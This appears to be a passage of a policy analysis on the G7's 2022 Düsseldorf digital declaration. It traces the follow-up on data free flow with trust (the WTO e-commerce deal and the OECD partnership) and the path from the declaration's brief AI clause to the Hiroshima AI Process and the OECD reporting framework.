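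The WTO's General Council discussed the deal's status in May and again, at length, in July. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted the deal was not a WTO agreement. Pakistan accepted the deal's content but objected to the participants' use of the WTO's director-general and staff without other members' consent, and India feared a precedent. The participants circulated written answers in September, but the council's next meeting, in October, ended without concrete decisions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

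Participants are preparing to ratify the agreement, with mid-2027 as the target (Omnitrans, *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force*, 2026). Some may struggle to meet that date. Switzerland opened its public consultation only on 14 October 2026 and will keep it open until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, *WTO*, 2026). Since May 2022, the American government has gone from backing the talks to contesting the status of their result. Even full ratification would not give the G7 a binding rule on data flows.

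### Data spaces

The fifth action had the least visible effect. The data protection authorities put "international data spaces" in the title of their Bonn communiqué and repeated the ministers' definition almost word for word. But their written summaries dealt with transfer tools, privacy-enhancing technologies, the removal of identifying details and similar subjects. None was about how to set up or govern a data space.

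In the data annex they adopted in Takasaki, the ministers returned to the older idea of sharing data in priority sectors, such as health care, climate and mobility, and didn't mention data spaces. Companies and public bodies went on building data spaces, but Germany's Catena-X was already being built before the plan, and nothing in the G7's later work shows that the promised exchange of knowledge helped such projects.

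### A partnership at the OECD

In Takasaki in 2023, the G7 digital ministers acknowledged "potential gaps in international governance" that made data free flow with trust (DFFT) hard to put into practice. Data policy involves privacy regulators, trade negotiators, security agencies and the authorities for individual sectors, and the ministers wanted a mechanism that would bring governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. They endorsed a new "Institutional Arrangement for Partnership" (IAP), and the G7 leaders did the same at their Hiroshima summit in May.

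The IAP was meant to give the work a permanent place, which the Düsseldorf plan had not done. Critics thought the need was obvious. In July 2023 ITIF urged the G7 to turn DFFT "from a concept and talking point into an action plan", although the ministers had adopted a document called an action plan 14 months earlier.

G7's *Concept Paper on Establishing an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership* (2023), from December of that year, proposed four first projects:

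- make the rules on cross-border transfers easier to find, possibly through an international repository;
- identify obstacles and common features in national rules, and work on compliance in particular sectors, such as cross-border payments;
- document real uses of privacy-enhancing technologies;
- promote the OECD principles on government access and persuade more countries to follow them.

These projects are more specific than anything in the 2022 plan. A repository, for instance, would help a small company that cannot pay lawyers in several countries. But the ministers only asked the IAP to "consider" the projects, and set no deadlines.

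They placed the arrangement at the OECD, which already had committees and staff working on data, and it became the DFFT Expert Community. Ruhr University Bochum's *OECD Expert Community* describes the group as newly established in April 2024, a year after Takasaki, and says that it supports the OECD's digital policy committee and the working party on data governance and privacy. The OECD's *Data flows and governance* describes the group's role as giving stakeholders a space to "inform the development of concrete responses" to practical problems.

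The clearest product of the IAP up to 2026 is an advisory network. Its members can prepare solutions, but they cannot approve a contract clause or change a privacy law. There is little evidence so far that they have made data transfers easier. In March 2026, a policy brief from the Global Solutions Initiative (2026) still described fragmented and uncertain rules as "pronounced challenges" for businesses.

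### What the compliance scores measure

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks every year whether members keep their summit promises. Its *2022 G7 Elmau Summit Final Compliance Report* (Sharma and Moharir, 2023) gave the members an average score of 91% for June 2022 to April 2023. That score does not cover the action plan on data, which the leaders had endorsed at Elmau. The analysts assessed 21 of the summit's several hundred commitments, and none of the 21 concerned DFFT.

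The digital economy item was a promise to empower citizens, "especially vulnerable groups", to use the internet safely and securely. Members scored 88%. A member got full marks for strong action on both security and helping vulnerable groups, and half marks for strong action on only one. Italy and Japan got half marks.

Even for the promises it covers, the score measures whether governments acted, regardless of whether the G7 prompted them. The first evidence given for Canada's full marks is an eight-week public consultation on cyber security that ended on 19 August 2022, so it must have opened around 24 June, two days before the summit began.

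### Data free flow with trust in 2026

The G7 still referred to DFFT four years after Düsseldorf. TECH7 (2026), a joint declaration by technology industry groups, credits Canada's 2025 presidency with reaffirming it. But when the digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, they gave it a single paragraph. Their four priorities were secure AI, the adoption of AI, the resilience and resource use of the digital sector, and the safety of minors online. The Japanese vice-minister argued that DFFT underpinned all four, according to the Japanese Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting*.

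In that paragraph, the G7 (2026) ministers stressed the importance of "maintaining trust-based data frameworks". In 2023 they had wanted to "operationalise" DFFT, which implied that work remained. The Paris declaration contains no new action on data flows and mentions neither the IAP nor data localisation.

The data protection authorities met a month later, also in Paris, and kept more of the 2022 agenda. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2026) promised to continue their dialogue on transfer tools and government access, and welcomed a Japanese project to collect the members' public enforcement cases in one place. They plan to meet again in 2027 under the American presidency.

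The Paris ministers added that governments must keep their "ability to address legitimate public policy objectives". Governments sometimes need that freedom, for example to protect health records. But the sentence also suits governments that require companies to keep data in the country, as does the word "domestic" in the Osaka declaration.

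## Artificial intelligence in the declaration and the link to the Hiroshima process

The Düsseldorf declaration addressed AI in a single clause, at the end, about Japan's plans for the following year. By the Paris meeting of 2026, AI accounted for two of the digital ministers' four priorities.

### The clause in paragraph 38

In the first of paragraph 38's two sentences, the G7 ministers "welcome the intention" of the coming Japanese presidency to continue work on online safety and DFFT. The second lists Japan's other digital priorities: technologies that enhance trust, networks "beyond 5G/6G" and "a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence". Read strictly, the welcome covers only the plans in the first sentence. The ministers did not commit even to discussing AI, so the clause on it is weaker than "we take note of".

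Neither the main text nor Annex 1, the action plan on data, uses the phrase "trustworthy AI" or mentions the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative for practical work on the technology. Neither Annex 2, the G7's *Principles for domestic legal frameworks* on electronic trade documents, nor the declaration on cyber resilience mentions AI. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications did not include AI among the six topics it listed in its summary of the meeting, although its minister was one of three chairs when the G7 discussed AI a year later.

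Ministers in Düsseldorf discussed some issues that they now treat as AI policy, but under other headings. For example, in 2022 they attributed the rising energy demand of data centres to digital technology in general, while the G7 (2026) ministers wrote that AI adoption would place "growing pressure on our energy grids".

The OECD adopted the best-known international principles on AI in 2019, but the three passages in the Düsseldorf texts that mention the organisation do not refer to them. In those passages, the ministers wanted to work with the OECD against disinformation, supported its drafting group on government access to personal data, and called for swift use of its recommendation on the digital security of critical activities.

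The G7 leaders mentioned GPAI seven weeks later in their communiqué from Elmau, but in a sentence about standards. They hoped that several forums would help to deliver "democratic and market-oriented standards" in technology, and they listed GPAI last, after a council for trade talks between the EU and the United States, the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) and a British conference called the Future Tech Forum. The leaders named GPAI as another place where friendly governments could talk about standards and did not ask it for anything on the risks of AI.

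### "Human-centric" and "trustworthy"

Neither the Düsseldorf declaration nor the texts that came before and after it define "human-centric". The nearest thing to a shared definition is in the OECD AI Principles of 2019, which contain five principles for the organisations and people that build and run AI:

- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- It should respect human rights, democratic values and fairness.
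- People should be able to understand when they are dealing with AI and challenge its results.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe.
- Those who develop or operate them should be accountable.

Trustworthy AI, as the OECD uses the term, meets all five of its principles. "Human-centric" is narrower, because "human-centred values" belong to the second principle. It concerns whose interests and rights a system serves, while "trustworthy" also covers whether the system works properly and whether anyone is accountable when it doesn't.

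A hospital might, for example, buy software that suggests which emergency patients to see first. The software is human-centric if its makers designed it for the patients' benefit and a nurse can overrule it. But it is not trustworthy if it produces nonsense when the hospital changes the format of its records, or if an attacker can move a patient down the list. A secure and accurate system for tracking political opponents would not be trustworthy either, because respect for rights is one of the conditions.

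Diplomats use the two words more loosely than this, and the ministers in Düsseldorf may not have chosen one over the other on purpose. The choice still matters for tracing a link to later work. Engineers can test robustness and security, and auditors can check them. Much of the G7's AI work from 2023 onwards was about such checks. A "human-centric approach" can mean almost any policy that a government considers good for people.

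### What the G7 had written about AI in 2021

The leaders of the G7 (2021) had already used the phrase in June 2021, when they met at Carbis Bay in England and wanted to rally partners around "our open and human centric approach to artificial intelligence". They meant to build on GPAI, which Canada and France had advanced during their presidencies in 2018 and 2019, and looked forward to its summit in Paris that November. They also noted that algorithms had in some cases entrenched old biases or created new ones, and supported common principles of data collection that would encourage organisations to address bias in their own systems.

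The digital ministers had met two months earlier, and the main text of their declaration did not mention AI. It applied the term "human-centric" to the digital ecosystem as a whole.

| Text | What it contains on AI | GPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers, April 2021 (main text) | Nothing | Not named |
| Leaders at Carbis Bay, June 2021 | A "human centric approach" and a warning about biased algorithms | Named as a basis for further work |
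| Ministers in Düsseldorf, May 2022 | One clause on Japan's plans | Not named |
| Leaders at Elmau, June 2022 (digital part) | Only the name of GPAI | Named as a forum for standards |
| Ministers in Takasaki, April 2023 | A full section and an action plan | Asked for practical projects on generative AI |

If the Düsseldorf declaration took anything on AI from the British presidency, it therefore came from the leaders' text and not the ministers'. The wording of paragraph 38 is close enough to the Carbis Bay text to suggest a connection. But G20 leaders had already committed to a human-centred approach to AI in Osaka in 2019, under a Japanese chair, so Japan did not need to borrow the phrase from Britain.

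### Privacy regulators and GPAI later in 2022

The strongest words on AI in the German presidency's digital programme came from the privacy regulators, who met in Bonn in September. In an annex to the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2022), Italy's regulator, the Garante, rejects the "indiscriminate use of AI applied to personal data" for mass surveillance that aims to control and manipulate people. According to the Garante, DFFT itself requires governments to refuse such uses. It wanted the seven countries to offer a "distinctive ethical and cultural model" for AI and a "virtuous alternative" for how public authorities use it.

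This is much firmer than anything from the ministers, who had not connected AI with either surveillance or DFFT. It is also vague where a government would need guidance, because the word "indiscriminate" leaves room for surveillance of selected people and the Garante offered no test for telling the two apart. The passage also had a lower status than the communiqué itself, since it appeared in an annex that summarises discussions, with a different authority preparing each topic. In the main text, the regulators named AI governance only as a subject on which they had begun to share views.

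In the same annex, the US Federal Trade Commission argued that strict limits on what data companies may collect, and for what purpose, could also reduce "algorithmic harms" to civil rights and economic opportunities. For example, a ban on collecting applicants' health information would keep employers from misusing it in hiring software. Regulators could do much of this with the privacy laws they already enforce, without waiting for a law on AI.

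The Garante claimed an "unequivocal and stringent competence" for data protection authorities in the governance of AI. It soon acted on that claim by ordering OpenAI, at the end of March 2023, to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for four weeks.

The ministers of GPAI's member countries met in Tokyo on 21 and 22 November 2022. They reaffirmed the OECD AI Principles and opposed "unlawful and irresponsible use" of AI (GPAI, 2022). Much of the rest of their declaration was about running the partnership. They welcomed Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Turkey as new members, supported a common fund for projects, and noted that the OECD had created a Working Party on AI Governance. That group would work on policy, while GPAI's experts ran projects on subjects such as data trusts, pandemics and climate change. Japan was about to take over as lead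 chair, so in 2023 it would lead both GPAI and the G7.

### The AI section adopted in Takasaki

The G7 ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April 2023 and gave AI a full section of their declaration. They reaffirmed their commitment to "human-centric and trustworthy AI based on the OECD AI Principles". They opposed the use of AI to suppress free expression and wanted AI rules to be "risk-based", which means stricter where a system can do more harm.

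The ministers also accepted that members would regulate AI differently. The EU was negotiating a binding AI Act at the time, while Japan and the United States relied mainly on voluntary guidance. The ministers sought "interoperability between AI governance frameworks" rather than a single approach, and adopted an action plan, Annex 5, on making tools for trustworthy AI work together across borders. These tools were laws and voluntary frameworks, technical standards, and assurance techniques, which check that a system does what its maker claims. If two countries' tools are comparable, a company that has tested a system for one market may not have to start again for the other.

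A further paragraph dealt with generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The ministers saw a need to "take stock in the near term" of its opportunities and problems. They planned discussions on copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use and wanted analysis from the OECD and practical projects from GPAI.

### Did Düsseldorf lead to Hiroshima?

The German presidency came between the British and Japanese ones, so the Düsseldorf declaration can naturally be read as a link between the 2021 declaration and the Hiroshima AI Process, the work on advanced AI that the G7 leaders set up in May 2023. This reading is right for data, since the ministers in Takasaki named the German action plan and the earlier British roadmap as a basis for their own work on DFFT. They also cited Düsseldorf on digital infrastructure and support for Ukraine, and mentioned the German presidency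 in connection with competition.

The ministers' account of AI policy began in 2016, when the G7 "initiated an international discussion on AI principles", continued with the OECD recommendation of 2019, and ended with the launch of GPAI in 2020. They left out Düsseldorf and the British presidency. The omission of Düsseldorf is unlikely to be an oversight, because the same ministers cited it wherever it had produced something to build on. Later ministers gave a similar account. In Paris they traced the Hiroshima process from Japan's presidency through those of Italy and Canada, and mentioned nothing before 2023.

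Some evidence does suggest a link. Near the start of the Takasaki declaration, the ministers said they were building on "the outcomes of past G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' meetings", and AI governance was one of the subjects that followed. That must include Düsseldorf, but it also includes every other past meeting. Paragraph 38 is better evidence, because it records Japan's announcement in May 2022 that it would focus on human-centric AI, which it then did. The announcement shows that AI was on Japan's agenda early, but not that the Düsseldorf meeting put it there. Japan had also chaired the G7 in 2016, when the discussion of AI principles began, and the G20 in 2019. Its long interest in AI can explain both the announcement and the section on AI a year later.

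The most interesting argument for a link is that the ministers approached data and AI in a similar way, accepting that national approaches varied and looking for ways to connect them. In Düsseldorf they wanted to use "commonalities" between data rules to make them interoperable. In Takasaki they praised the OECD for mapping "the commonalities and differences between trustworthy AI frameworks", also for the sake of interoperability.

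The resemblance is weak evidence that one text was based on the other. The method was older than Düsseldorf. In 2021 the G7 ministers had already supported an OECD project on mapping commonalities in the rules for data transfers, and in Düsseldorf they credited a G20 declaration from Rome with the search for common features. The OECD did the mapping for both data and AI, and its staff would have approached both in the same way. Seven governments that cannot agree on a common law also have few alternatives to interoperability, so they would probably have pursued it on AI even without an action plan on data. Proving a direct link would require a draft or an official's account showing that the data plan served as the model for Annex 5.

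### The effect of ChatGPT

A rival explanation for the Hiroshima process is the sudden spread of generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, more than six months after Düsseldorf and five months before Takasaki. Tens of millions of people were soon using it, and governments had to respond to a product that could write essays and computer code but also produced false information. The Takasaki declaration does not name ChatGPT, but the ministers justified new discussions on the grounds that generative AI was "increasingly prominent across countries and sectors".

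The GPAI declaration, which ministers adopted in Tokyo eight days before the release of ChatGPT, is a useful comparison. Many of the same governments took part and AI was their only subject, but they didn't mention generative AI. Japan, which was about to take the chair, said its aim for the year was a "resilient society through AI deployment and empowerment of citizens". Five months later the G7 ministers considered generative AI urgent, and three weeks after that their leaders created the Hiroshima process to address it.

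The OECD Principles were already four years old, and Japan had announced its focus on AI before ChatGPT existed. Without ChatGPT, the ministers at Takasaki would probably still have adopted a section on trustworthy AI, and perhaps even the action plan on tools. It is much harder to imagine the heads of government setting up a separate process on generative AI within three weeks. Paragraph 38 reflects the agenda that Japan would have pursued anyway. The subject and speed of the Hiroshima process were mostly due to what happened after November 2022.

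### From the code of conduct to the Paris declaration

In October 2023 the G7 leaders agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Its 11 actions include testing for risks, protecting systems against theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The Düsseldorf declaration contained nothing addressed to AI developers, so the code was a new kind of G7 text.

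Without reporting, it is hard to tell whether organisations follow a code. The G7 therefore asked the OECD for a reporting framework, which was developed during Italy's presidency in 2024 and opened in February 2025. According to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026), organisations answer questions under seven themes, including risk evaluation, security, incident management and the labelling of AI content, and the OECD publishes the answers. It published 25 reports in 2025. G7 ministers, meeting under Canada's presidency, credited the framework with "reinforcing accountability" (G7, 2025).

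The OECD revised the framework in 2026. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so that readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out. The new version is also simpler for small firms and covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The ministers in Paris commended the revision in May 2026 and called the framework a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to AI risk more coherent.

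Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September. Seven came from Japanese companies, the same number as in the first batch of 19 in April 2025, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). All of the growth therefore came from outside Japan. Still, 31 is a small number for a technology that companies develop all over the world, and each organisation describes its own conduct. A company can tick a box to report that it tests its models before release, but this doesn't show that the tests would catch a dangerous fault.

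Interoperability remained the aim. *Bridging frameworks*, an article on the OECD's AI site, describes where the revised framework overlaps with the EU's instruments under the AI Act and where it diverges from them. The comparison is useful to a company that must comply with the Act and also reports voluntarily, since it may be able to reuse some information for both. However, as with transfers of health data, the voluntary arrangement does not change the legal duties.

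Governments outside the G7 can support the process through its Friends Group, which started in May 2024 and had 69 countries and the EU as members by August 2026. The ministers discussed AI again at an online meeting on 20 October 2026. As 春夏冬 reports, the French chair's statement covered the misuse of the most advanced models for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. Ministers discussed measures developers could take before and after release. They also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's digital, cyber security, financial and foreign policy work on such models, but did not decide to create one.
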